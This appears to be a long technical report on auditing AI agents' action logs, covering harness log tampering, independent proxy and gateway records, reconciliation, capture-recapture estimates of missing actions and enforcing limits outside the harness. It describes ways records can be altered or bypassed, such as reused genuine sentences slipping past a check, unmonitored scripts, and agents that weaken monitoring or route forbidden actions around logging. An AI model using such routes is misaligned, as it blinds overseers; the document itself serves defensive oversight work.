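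Dai and colleagues deliberately made these alterations hard to spot, revising the script that produced them until Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both. Clumsier edits would be easier to catch, but entries can also be missing without careful tampering. SWE-agent's records looked orderly even where it had dropped tool calls.

In the test on aider described earlier, the models couldn't tell records with a missing reply from faithful ones either. Invented text was easier to notice, but only for a reader looking for it. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records with an added sentence when asked if they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

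### Recording from outside the harness

A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on the machine it runs on. Dai and colleagues put their second record at these two points. It works as follows:

1. A program called a proxy sits between the harness and the model. It stores every request the harness sends and every reply the model returns.
2. Another program records every process that starts on the machine and every file that changes. A later version also records each process's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded.
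3. A third program copies the harness's own record as it grows, so that later edits show up.
4. All of this goes into a database table that accepts new rows but no changes. A hash chain links the rows, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
5. After the run, a script splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
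6. The omission check looks for each unit from the model traffic in the harness's record. Anything it can't find there is an omission.
7. The reverse check looks for each unit of the harness's record in the model traffic. Anything it can't find there is an addition or a changed entry.

A harness legitimately records some text that never passes between it and the model, so the reverse check needs exemptions. One harness adds a notice that an action was not executed. Another shortens long tool outputs before sending them to the model but keeps the full version in its record. In several harnesses, the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, because the run is over. The exemptions depend on where a text appears in the record and how it relates to the traffic, not on particular phrases. Otherwise a harness could get a false entry past the check by including an exempt phrase in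 it.

The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The second record needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. In practice it used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder kept every version.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks in Dai and colleagues' audit comes with anything like this, and fourteen either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete the record in normal use. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it doesn't show what records closed products such as Claude Code keep.

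### What the comparison found

The first demanding test used records from runs with DeepSeek as the agent's model. Dai and colleagues had not used these records to write their matching rules, and they ran the checks on each record alone, as an auditor would. The checks detected 109 of 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 additions.

With only the exemptions named beforehand, the reverse check in this test flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, almost a third. Most of these false alarms came from harmless final tool outputs. Exempting those and a few other cases reduced the number to one. But the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records, so the lower figure isn't a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate on new records.

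They therefore fixed all the rules and made 84 new runs, using three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. To make sure the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 clean records from the two tests with the traffic of a different run, and the reverse check flagged all 199. When they later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules, the checks found 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean records.

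The omission check correctly reported 15 of the 84 unaltered records. All 15 came from SWE-agent, which had left out tool calls. Its records held 375 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 made, a capture rate of 91 percent, which can't be calculated from the log alone.

In a further test, a model that knew the rules and had the second record tried to add one false entry to each of 100 records without detection. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the record, and all of them passed the original check, which tests whether a text occurred but not how often. A stricter version, which lets each recorded text account for only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

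Counting requires the stricter kind of matching. If an agent requests the same web page ten times and the log keeps only one entry, a check that looks for each request anywhere in the log will find all ten. The same weakness caused 12 of the omission check's 14 misses on model text and tool calls in an earlier test, because the record held a second copy of the altered text.

The operator of this second record could have rewritten it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the copies stored by the model provider. For all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, the provider's copy matched the proxy's exactly. This check depends on what the provider keeps. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those also matched, but no outside party could confirm the other 158.

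### What the outside recorder can't see

Each run lasted at most seven minutes, and one operator ran them all. An agent that works all day will run into more restarts, full disks and broken connections, and these tests don't show how well the recorder would handle them.

An entry can also be false even when it matches what the model saw. In 11 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness change a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the proxy stored the false result. The recorder on the machine exposed all 11 cases because the test program's exit code still showed a failure. The proxy also can't be used to check the final tool output, which never reaches it. Across the 84 runs, the checks missed one changed entry, a final output in which "FAILED" had been changed to "PASSED". An exit code can reveal such a change, but not most other changes to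 the text.

The method assumes that nothing bypasses the recorder. In the 84 runs, the researchers enforced this by allowing the harness to connect to the network only through the proxy, and no connection to anywhere else succeeded. An agent that has to visit websites needs more outbound connections.

This recorder also couldn't count the requests in the running example. If a script downloads 500 pages, the record will show only one new process and perhaps 500 new files. To enforce a limit on outside requests, an overseer needs a record made where the requests leave the system.

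### Gateways, usage reports and other outside meters

Several other records can serve as the second one. The table assumes that someone other than the agent's team controls them.

| Record | What it counts | Usual delay | When it can fail together with the harness's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Requests, or only connections if the traffic stays encrypted | Seconds | When both use the same storage, or the agent has a route that avoids both |
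| Provider's usage report | Tokens, and the use of some tools the provider runs | Minutes | Seldom, but both miss a script's outside requests |
| Provider's invoice | Money per month | Days after the month ends | Seldom, but it may share errors with the usage report |
| Network counter | Bytes or packets | Seconds | When a restart resets the counter and interrupts the log |
| Receiving site's log | Requests that reach that site | Minutes to days | Seldom |

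A gateway is the most useful of these for checking a request limit, provided it can distinguish individual requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, and one encrypted connection can carry hundreds of requests. A gateway that only passes the connection along can record its destination and how much data it carried, but not the number of requests. To count them, the gateway has to decrypt the traffic or receive the requests before encryption. It may then have access to passwords and private documents, so it should store only what the count needs. Zhao recommends this restriction, along with routinely comparing the gateway's record with the agent's log. He also points out that a match between the two doesn't rule out actions that bypassed both.

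For a token limit, the provider's usage reports are usually better than any meter the operator could build. Providers charge for tokens, so they have little reason to undercount them, while an operator trying to stay within a limit has a reason to.

According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, token counts typically appear in its usage reports within five minutes of a request, in intervals as short as one minute. One query can cover 1,440 one-minute intervals, a full day, so an overseer can find the minute when the log and the provider's count diverged. The reports can separate usage by API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's program, so an operator should give each agent its own key. They also count web searches that Anthropic runs on its own computers, which the operator's gateway would not record.

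An overseer needs to check what a usage report covers before relying on it. Anthropic's usage report leaves out code run on the company's servers, which appears only in the cost report. For organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan, the usage report also omits Claude Code in the terminal, code editors and the desktop app. The cost report includes usage-based charges for these, but not usage covered by a user's subscription. Anthropic warns these customers that they can't reconcile the two reports. If an overseer compares an Enterprise customer's Claude Code log with the usage report and finds no tokens in the report, this doesn't show that the log is wrong.

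Even two reports from one provider for the same work can differ slightly. OpenAI's *Usage*, a reference page for developers, attributes this to small differences in how it records usage and spending, and recommends the cost figures for financial purposes. But the cost figures are less detailed. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes one-minute intervals for usage but not for billing, and Anthropic's cost report has only daily totals.

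Providers' reporting also fails. IsDown's *Outage in Usage Reporting* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks service failures, describes an outage of about 16 hours in March that kept Anthropic's customers from seeing their usage and costs. Such an outage can delay a check without erasing the counts. Anthropic's newer cost report includes a field for when its data was refreshed, so an overseer can tell whether a total is current.

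**Invoices.** An invoice arrives too late to stop an agent and usually covers too long a period to check a daily limit. According to OpenAI's *How do I export monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard*, Enterprise invoices cover calendar months and usually arrive a few days after the month ends. Since April 2026, these invoices have not included detailed API costs, so customers have to export a daily breakdown. If the export and the invoice disagree, OpenAI suggests checking whether both cover the same organisation and the same dates in UTC.

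A monthly total can still prove that a daily limit was broken. Suppose an agent may use 5 million tokens a day, and its bill for a 30-day month covers 160 million. Thirty days at the limit come to 150 million, so the agent must have gone over on at least one day, though the bill doesn't show which. A bill for 140 million wouldn't show whether the agent kept to the limit, because it could have used 10 million on one day and less on the others.

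A router's counter measures bytes, which can't be converted directly into a number of requests. But it can provide an upper bound on that number, which is otherwise hard to get. If every request takes at least 500 bytes and the agent's machine sent 450,000 bytes to outside addresses, it sent at most 900 requests. In practice the bound is usually loose, because some requests contain long documents and modern web connections compress repeated information so well that the smallest possible request may be far below 500 bytes.

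The log of a website that receives the agent's requests is independent of everything the operator runs, but it covers only that site. If an agent visits 200 sites, its overseer would need the cooperation of 200 owners. These logs are more practical when an agent sends nearly all its requests to one service. They can also miss requests that an intermediate cache answers before they reach the site.

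Two records can fail together even if different teams own them. If the harness and a gateway run by another team send their entries to the same storage system, the failure that lost 65 log entries on the invented Tuesday could have removed the same requests from both records. The two records should be stored in different systems, and different people should have permission to delete entries from each.

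### Matching 870 log entries with 940 gateway entries

Suppose that on Thursday the harness's log again holds 870 entries and the gateway's log holds 940, both below the limit of 1,000. These totals are not enough to conclude that the harness missed exactly 70 requests or that the agent stayed 60 requests under the limit.

To check, the overseer matches individual entries in the log with those in the gateway's record. The harness attaches an identifier to each request it sends, and the gateway records that identifier. For requests without identifiers, the overseer compares the destination and the time. Each entry can be matched only once. The overseer also looks at the gateway's entries from a few minutes before and after Thursday, in case a request has different dates in the two records.

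This produces 760 pairs and leaves 110 unmatched entries in the log and 180 in the gateway's record. The overseer then identifies each leftover entry.

| Found in | Entries | Explanation | Counts toward Thursday's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 760 | Requests the agent made through the harness | Yes |
| Log only | 60 | Sent by a subagent on another machine, which doesn't use the gateway | Yes |
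| Log only | 24 | Second copies of entries that already have a match | No |
| Log only | 16 | Answered from a stored copy, so nothing left the machine | No |
| Log only | 10 | Sent just before midnight on Wednesday but logged after it | No, they count for Wednesday |
| Gateway only | 118 | Sent by scripts that the harness didn't monitor | Yes |
| Gateway only | 32 | Automatic retries and redirects | Yes |
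| Gateway only | 22 | Updates to the machine's operating system | No |
| Gateway only | 8 | Sender unknown | Unresolved |

The agent therefore sent at least

760 + 60 + 118 + 32 = 970

requests. The log had missed 150 requests, not 70, but 50 entries that shouldn't count had made its total look better. The gateway's total was also too low, because the 60 requests from the other machine outnumbered the 30 entries that weren't, or might not have been, the agent's.

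The agent stayed within its limit on Thursday only if no more than 30 of its requests are missing from both records, or no more than 22 if the eight unresolved requests were also the agent's. The 60 requests from the other machine show that requests can bypass the gateway. A script on that machine could have sent more that appear in neither record, so the overseer still can't tell whether the agent stayed within its limit without knowing the maximum number of such requests.

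**Errors in sorting.** Every exclusion lowers the total, so an operator benefits from labelling an inconvenient entry as a system update. The overseer should exclude an entry only on evidence, such as the name of the program that sent it. Here, counting all 22 updates and the eight unresolved requests would bring the total to exactly 1,000, so these labels can't create or hide a breach by themselves. They do determine how many requests both records could have missed without a breach.

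**Errors in matching.** If the log has a genuine requests, the gateway has b, and m of them are the same, the number of different requests is

a + b − m.

For Thursday this is 820 + 910 − 760 = 970. Each true pair that the overseer fails to match lowers m by one and raises the result by one. If the clocks differed enough to break up 31 true pairs, the result would be 1,001, and the overseer would report a breach that the evidence doesn't support. Matching too loosely pairs different requests, so the total leaves some of them out. When the times are unreliable, the overseer should calculate the total with both strict and loose matching, and report a breach only if both totals show one.

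### When the totals agree

Matching totals can be more misleading than different ones because they give people no reason to investigate. Suppose the log and the gateway each record 900 genuine requests, but only 780 appear in both, so each record is missing 120 that the other has. The totals match, but the agent sent at least 900 + 900 − 780 = 1,020 requests and exceeded its limit.

Comparing the number of entries can also miss errors within a single record, because lost and duplicated entries can cancel out and changed entries don't affect the total. In Dai and colleagues' test on unfamiliar records, matching the contents found all 28 changed entries, while comparing the number of entries would have found none.

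Comparing totals is still a useful quick check, because a large difference means that at least one record is wrong or that the two count different things. But when reporting whether the agent stayed within its limit, the overseer should state how many entries matched, how many appeared only in the log, and how many appeared only in the second record.

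## Estimating how many actions are missing

Matching two records shows which actions appear in only one of them, but not how many are missing from both. An overseer with a single log can't learn even that much. In both cases, the overseer can estimate the number of missing actions by making assumptions about how they went missing. An estimate can't meet Zhao's standard for the verdict "supported", which requires proof, but it can show how likely it is that the agent stayed within its limit.

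### Correcting one log for a known capture rate

Suppose the harness logs each action with probability p, independently of the others. If the agent performs N actions, the log will hold Np entries on average, so dividing the number of entries r by p gives an estimate of N:

N̂ = r/p.

Because of chance, r will usually be a little above or below Np. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is Np(1 − p), a standard result found in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018). Dividing r by p divides the variance by p², which gives

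Var(N̂) = Np(1 − p)/p² = N(1 − p)/p.

For 870 entries and p = 0.90, the estimated total is 870/0.90 ≈ 967 requests. The variance is about 107, so the standard deviation is about 10.4. A one-sided 95 percent upper bound adds 1.645 standard deviations, or 17 requests, for a total of about 984. If the agent had sent more requests than that, a log of 870 or fewer entries would occur less than 5 percent of the time. An overseer who knows that p is 0.90 can be fairly confident that the agent stayed within 1,000 requests.

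With p = 0.85, the estimate is 1,024 requests and the upper bound is about 1,046. An overseer who knows only that p lies between 0.85 and 0.90 cannot tell whether the agent breached the limit that day. If p were exactly 0.85, the evidence would favour a breach, because an agent that sent exactly 1,000 requests would leave 870 or more log entries only about 4 percent of the time.

Lowering p by five percentage points raised the estimate by 57 requests, more than three times the 17 that the upper bound adds for chance. The upper bound passes 1,000 once p falls below about 0.887, so an overseer who believes p is 0.90 would miss this if the true value were little more than one percentage point lower. For busier agents, an error in p matters even more relative to chance. With 87,000 entries, the allowance for chance is about 170 requests, but the same change in p raises the estimate by almost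 5,700.

### Sampling, where the operator chooses p

The operator knows p exactly only when the loss comes from deliberate sampling. At a sampling rate of 1 percent, each entry kept represents about 100 original ones, as the software company Elastic explains in *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now lets programs note on each entry how much sampling they applied. According to Elastic, the standard's major software libraries long lacked a ready-made way to do this, so entries arrived without the information. An overseer can correct such a log only if someone remembers the sampling rate.

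The sampling rate can vary between entries. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) describes a method in which software keeps records of rare or important operations more often than records of routine ones, while still allowing unbiased estimates of totals, such as how often one service called another. In the simplest case, each kept entry counts as one divided by its probability of being kept, so an entry kept with probability 0.1 counts as ten.

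An estimate from a small sample is imprecise even when p is known. If the harness keeps one request in ten and the log contains 87 entries, the estimate is 870 requests, but the upper bound is about 1,016. Sampling at this rate is fine for watching trends but too coarse for deciding whether an agent stayed within 1,000 requests.

### Measuring p with known test actions

For accidental losses, the operator can measure p by performing a known number of actions and checking how many reach the log. A test for outside requests could work as follows:

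1. The overseer sets up a server to receive the test requests, so that its log shows how many really arrived.
2. Test requests go out through every known path, including the browsing tool, the command line, scripts and subagents. Each has a unique marker in its address.
3. The tests run over several days, in busy hours as well as quiet ones.
4. After the usual delay, the overseer searches the stored log for the markers, using the same search as for ordinary entries.
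5. The overseer subtracts the test requests before estimating the agent's own total.

If the log holds all 300 of 300 test requests, p could still be a little below 1. The chance that all 300 reach the log is p³⁰⁰, and this stays above 5 percent as long as p is at least

0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.990.

The 95 percent lower bound on p is therefore about 99 percent. This calculation is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, which guarantees at least the stated confidence. An astronomy paper, *Deficit of wide binaries in the eta Chamaeleontis young cluster*, sets out the general version, which usually needs a computer. With p at 99 percent, 870 entries give an upper bound of about 884 requests. Each of the two bounds can fail 5 percent of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90 percent, not 95.

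Suppose instead that only 270 of the 300 test requests reach the log. The estimate of p is then 0.90, but it has an error of its own. With n test actions, the variance of the estimated total becomes approximately

N(1 − p)/p × (1 + N/n).

The 1 in the bracket comes from chance in the day's log, and N/n comes from chance in the tests. The tests add more uncertainty than the log whenever there are fewer test actions than real ones. Here the bracket is about 4.2, which raises the upper bound from 984 to about 1,002, so the day that looked safe when p was known to be 0.90 is now undecided. With 1,000 tests and the same share logged, the upper bound would be about 991.

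Dividing by an estimated p also makes the result slightly too high on average. *Two-Stage and Sequential Unbiased Estimation of N in Binomial Trials* (2021) avoids this bias by having the operator perform test actions until a fixed number, m, have reached the log, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance. If this takes T tests, rT/m averages exactly N, because r averages Np, T averages m/p, and the two are independent. With hundreds of tests the bias is less than one request, so this method matters mainly when the operator can run only a few.

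**Testing the wrong mix.** The result covers only the paths tested. Suppose tests find that the log captures 99 percent of requests from the browsing tool but only 50 percent of those from scripts. If 820 of the 870 entries came from the tool and 50 from scripts, the estimate is

820/0.99 + 50/0.50 ≈ 928.

An operator who tested only the tool would estimate 879. One who ran equal numbers of tests on each path and pooled them would get a capture rate of 74.5 percent and an estimate of 1,168, which looks like a clear breach. The overseer should correct each path separately or run tests in the same proportions as the agent's real requests. If a path has a capture rate of zero, there are no logged actions to scale up, and a path that nobody knows about gets no tests.

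Ecologists make similar assumptions when they estimate how many snares searchers miss. *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* assumes that searchers find each snare independently and that all snares within one site are equally easy to find. In agent monitoring, a path corresponds to a site. One difference is that the operator of a harness may know about the tests. Software that recognises the test server's address could log every test request and still omit others, so an outside auditor should make the tests look ordinary and not announce them.

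### Estimating what two records both missed

The overseer can use a second record instead of test actions. Suppose that, after reconciliation, the harness's log has 900 genuine requests and the gateway's has 800, and 750 appear in both. The overseer has seen 900 + 800 − 750 = 950 different requests. The harness's log contains 750 of the gateway's 800 requests, or 93.75 percent. If it contains the same share of all requests, the total is 900/0.9375 = 960.

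Biologists have long counted animals this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. With a entries in one record, b in the other and m matches, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

N̂ = ab/m,

and the number that both records missed is (a − m)(b − m)/m. Here that is 150 × 50/750 = 10, the difference between 960 and 950.

The estimate is unreliable when there are few matches, and it breaks down when there are none. The Chapman estimator reduces this bias:

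N̂ = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give it together with its estimated variance,

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)].

The Chapman estimate for the two records is again 960, with a standard deviation of only 3.6 and a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of about 966. On these figures, the agent was comfortably within its limit.

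The range is much wider when the lists overlap less. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used the same formulas to estimate how many of 2,000 betting markets were of a particular kind. A keyword search flagged 49, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists, which gave an estimate of about 91 with a 95 percent range of 78 to 104. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic, not a total, because the two searches tend to find the same markets, which makes the estimate too low.

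*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies methods of this family to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the assumptions behind the basic formula. For an agent's requests, they are:

- Both records cover the same fixed set of requests, such as one agent's outside requests on one day.
- Every request has the same chance of entering a given record.
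- Whether one record catches a request has no bearing on whether the other does.
- The overseer matches the entries without error.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* considered similar assumptions for a real count. The set was fixed, since people who have died don't leave it. To check whether each death was equally likely to be recorded, the study compared the people on its two lists by sex, age, season and place, and made separate estimates where they differed. But privacy rules made it almost impossible to assess how accurately records were matched between the lists. Two lists were also too few to test for independence, so the study assumed it on the grounds that different organisations had compiled them.

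Matching errors alone can reverse the finding about the agent. If the overseer fails to recognise 37 of the 750 pairs, the estimate rises from 960 to 1,010.

### Records that miss the same actions

Two records may have different owners and no connection, and still tend to miss the same requests because some requests are harder to record than others. Suppose an agent sends 800 requests through its browsing tool, and each record independently catches 95 percent of them. It also sends 250 from background programs, of which each record catches 20 percent. On average, the records would contain:

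| | In each record | In both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool | 760 | 722 | 800 | 800 |
| Background programs | 50 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| All together | 810 | 732 | 896 | 1,050 |

The pooled estimate is 154 too low, so an agent that broke its limit appears to be well within it. Almost all the matches come from the easy requests, which makes both records look more complete than they are. Estimating the two kinds of request separately gives correct results, but the overseer can do this only if the records show which kind each request was.

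*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes this cause from communication between the lists, whether planned or not. A harness and a gateway that send entries to the same storage system are connected in this second way. With either cause, the estimated total is too low if being in one record makes a request more likely to be in the other. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that researchers often find this kind of dependence in public health and population surveys.

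Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens when one record mostly covers scripts and the other mostly covers the browsing tool, because few actions then appear in both.

The data can't show how strong the dependence is, because that depends on the number of requests in neither record. But the overseer can work out how strong it would have to be to change the verdict. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure dependence by the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one record catches a request already in the other with the odds that it catches a request the other missed. Writing OR for this ratio, the number missing from both records is

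OR × (a − m)(b − m)/m.

For the log and the gateway, this is 10 × OR. If the two records are independent, OR = 1 and the total is the original estimate of 960. If the overseer assumes only that OR is between 1/3 and 3, the total is between about 953 and 980, before allowing for chance. The total reaches 1,000 when OR is 5. The gateway recorded 750 of the 900 logged requests, odds of 5 to 1, so an OR of 5 means that it recorded only half of the requests the log missed. In that case, 50 requests would be only in the gateway's record and another 50 would be in neither.

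Engineers can address this statistical argument by investigating whether the gateway catches at least half of the requests that the harness misses. It probably does if most of those requests come from scripts on a machine behind the gateway, but it doesn't if they come from a machine that bypasses the gateway.

The Thursday records described earlier fail on this point. The log has 820 genuine requests and the gateway has 910, with 760 in both, which gives an estimated total of 982, or about 12 missing from both. But all 60 requests found only in the log came from a subagent's machine that doesn't use the gateway. The estimate therefore assumes that the harness misses the same share of requests on that machine as on the main one, which nobody has checked. If the subagent works mainly through scripts, far more than 12 could be missing.

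Calculating the total for several possible strengths of dependence is useful even when the true strength can't be determined. In the example in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), assuming weak dependence hardly changed the results, but under stronger dependence the new ranges no longer contained the estimates made under independence.

Two lists are independent by design if one of them is a random sample of the whole population. Doerfler and colleagues studied this arrangement using records of breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. One list came from hospital reports, and the other came from trained staff reviewing the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. However unrepresentative the hospital reports were, they would not bias the result.

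In the simplest version, the reviewers examine each case with a known probability s. The estimate is the number of cases on the ordinary list plus u/s, where u is the number of cases found only in the sample. The variance of the estimate is u(1 − s)/s². Suppose a gateway keeps a random fifth of all requests, and 20 of those are missing from a log of 870. The estimate is 870 + 20/0.2 = 970, with an upper bound of about 1,003. If the gateway kept half of all requests and 50 of those were missing from the log, the estimate would be the same, but the upper bound would be about 986.

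A gateway that can sample from all requests can usually count them all, which is simpler and exact. Sampling is useful when each case takes effort to examine, for example when a person has to work out whether the agent or someone else made a purchase.

### What bursts and changing behaviour do to the estimates

All the variances above are for requests that go missing independently. If storage loses entries in batches of 30, the 870 surviving entries are 29 batches. With p = 0.90, the estimate is still 967, but its variance is 30 times as large. Calculated exactly, the upper bound is 36 batches, or 1,080 requests, compared with 984 for independent losses.

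Test actions are also less informative when log entries are lost in bursts. Three hundred test requests sent within ten minutes will probably all be logged or all be lost, so they provide little more information than one request would. Spreading them over several weeks gives a much better estimate of how often outages occur. Finding out whether one occurred on a particular Tuesday still requires tests on that day or a signal from the logger.

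With two records, an outage in one does little harm to the estimate as long as the other keeps working, because the matches between them show how many requests the failed one missed. An outage in both at once removes the same requests from each, so the estimate leaves them out. If it hides 100 requests, the estimate in the example above is still 960, although the agent sent about 1,060.

Loss that depends on the agent's behaviour is harder to correct for, because the capture rate p changes along with the count it is used to correct. The agent that shifted much of its work to unmonitored scripts between Monday and Wednesday is an example. Dividing Wednesday's 700 entries by Monday's capture rate gives an estimate of about 715 actions, but the true total was 1,200.

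The best defence against a change in the mix of paths is to measure the share of actions logged separately for each path, and to repeat the tests after any change of model, harness or task. It also helps to look for signs that the mix has changed, such as a rise in the number of scripts started. A second record corrects for the change only if it covers the new path; if both records miss scripts, the estimate will be as wrong as one from a single log.

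### Recovering information from the agents' own text

When log entries are gone and no second record exists, some information may survive in what the agents wrote. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports experiments on this that draw on implicit execution tracing, a method described in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). When several agents write one text together, the method identifies which agent wrote which part after all names and logs have disappeared.

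Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, the key and the last few tokens determine a slight bias in its choice of the next token. Later, an auditor who has the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary between agents wherever the best match changes.

The researchers tested this on groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent, or down a tree. The method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models using only the text assigned at most about 32 percent correctly, and two older ways of embedding such signals reached 74 to 84 percent. The method also recovered an order of handovers close to the true one, scoring 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

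A harder test used records of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible for the failure. With names intact and no hidden signal, three methods that used a language model identified the right agent 35 to 54 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4 percent. Using the hidden signal to restore the names raised accuracy to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, so the methods still blamed the wrong agent, or none, about three quarters of the time.

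These results are about authorship and don't estimate how many actions are missing. The method can't recover a request that leaves no text in the final output, and an agent may make one tool call or fifty before writing a passage. The method could help divide a known amount of surviving text among subagents, but not their discarded drafts or reasoning. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues say that recovery can't check policies, repair altered records, or replace good logging.

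The method also requires every agent to use its key from the start, and heavy rewriting of the text gradually removes the signal. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test agents or people who deliberately suppress or forge it. The same research group developed and tested the method, and *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case.

### The chance of missing every forbidden action

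For a forbidden action, the overseer usually wants to know whether it happened at all. If an agent performs k forbidden actions and the log catches each one independently with probability p, the chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

If a log records each action independently with probability p = 0.90, the chance that it misses all of an agent's harmful actions is 10 percent for one action, 1 percent for two and 0.1 percent for three. Even a mediocre log should therefore reveal an agent that misbehaves often, though it can easily miss a single incident.

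The formula fails when the same cause hides all the actions. Suppose p is 0.90 because the harness records every request except those sent by scripts, which make up 10 percent of the total. If each of three forbidden requests independently has a 10 percent chance of being sent by a script, the chance that the log misses all three is 0.1 percent. But if one script sends all three, the log will miss them all. Forbidden actions are especially likely to be hidden by the same cause, since an agent that finds a way around a restriction will probably use it again. An agent may also have weakened the monitoring first, as in OpenAI's October disclosure.

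The chance that a forbidden action occurred on a day when the log shows none depends on how often such actions occur as well as on p, so with p = 0.90 it is not simply 10 percent. If the action occurs on one day in a hundred, once per day, the chance is about 0.1 percent. If it occurs on half of all days, again once per day, the chance is about 9 percent.

### Setting a warning threshold

An operator can use a lower bound on the capture rate to act before the agent reaches its limit. Suppose the log always captures at least a share c of the agent's actions. Then r ≥ cN, so N can't be larger than r/c. If L is the limit, the agent can't have reached it while the log holds fewer than

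c × L

entries. With c = 0.85 and a limit of 1,000, the operator should act at 850 entries. A log with 870 entries has already passed that point.

This guarantee holds only if c is the smallest share the log ever captures, including on days with outages. If 0.85 is only the probability that the log captures each request, an agent that has sent exactly 1,000 requests will have fewer than 850 entries almost half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of a warning by the 1,000th request, the operator has to act at about 831 entries.

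Lowering the alarm threshold to allow for missing actions causes false alarms. Suppose the capture rate is actually 97 percent, and the agent's daily total is equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 1,000, so it never exceeds its limit of 1,000. A threshold of 850 then sets off an alarm once the agent has sent about 876 requests, which happens on 31 percent of days. If better tests let the operator raise c from 0.85 to 0.95, the threshold rises to 950 and false alarms fall to about 5 percent of days, so the tests are worth running even if the agent never breaks a rule.

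How much a false alarm matters depends on what the operator does next. Checking the gateway's count takes little effort, while stopping the agent could waste a day's work. A sensible policy is to check the count at the cautious threshold and stop the agent only if the check can't show that it is still under its limit.

The threshold also has to allow for delay. If entries take five minutes to arrive and the agent can send ten requests a minute, it may send another 50 before anyone can react. The operator should then treat the limit as 950, which puts the threshold at 0.85 × 950, or 807 entries.

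## Enforcing limits without relying on the log

An operator can count what an agent has used and stop it at the limit, or require permission for each action and stop granting it once the allowance is used up. If the count comes from the harness's log, each missing entry lets the agent take one extra action. On the invented Tuesday, a rule to stop the agent at 1,000 log entries would not have stopped it, because the log held only 870 entries when the agent had sent 1,040 requests. If each request had needed one of 1,000 permits, the agent could have sent only 1,000, even if the harness had logged none of them.

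Counting resource use afterwards can fail to enforce a limit even with a perfect record, because an action has already used the resource by the time it is counted. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran an agent that kept retrying a task under a spending cap of 2 cents. Three setups limited the number of steps or turns, and two added up the cost after each call to the model. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Software that set aside an estimated maximum cost before each call never did. Khan used a setting that makes the model's replies nearly identical, so the 30 runs amount to little more than one demonstration. But setting money aside first also prevented overspending in a separate set of 160 runs, most of them with more varied replies.

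### Limits set outside the harness

The company that supplies a resource is often best placed to limit it. If a model provider refuses calls once an account has used 5 million tokens, the agent can't use more through that account, however little the harness logged. Khan notes that software on the customer's side can't bypass such a cap, but that the cap is coarse. It can't divide an allowance among the agents in one session or add up use across several providers. It also suits tokens better than outside requests, since no single supplier can count all the requests of an agent that visits 200 websites. Operators should check what happens at the limit, because some spending budgets only trigger a warning.

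A prepaid balance limits how much money an agent can lose. With $50 in the account and automatic top-ups turned off, the loss should stay close to $50 no matter what the log missed. It may go slightly over because the final price of a call can depend on the response. Khan describes a payment service that rejects requests once the balance is empty but can't stop a request already under way from costing more than was left. A prepaid balance doesn't limit free actions, such as downloading most web pages.

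Expiring credentials limit how long an agent has access. If a key works for ten minutes, a forgotten script loses access when the key expires, even if nobody finds it. But the script can send any number of requests before then, and a program that can renew its own key can continue indefinitely. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental system for running agents in which a permission can have both an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Neither limit restricts use of a public website that requires no credential.

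A time limit on the whole run bounds the number of requests only if something also limits their rate. Suppose the network allows ρ requests a minute on average, plus a burst of at most B, and the agent runs for T minutes. Then

N ≤ ρT + B.

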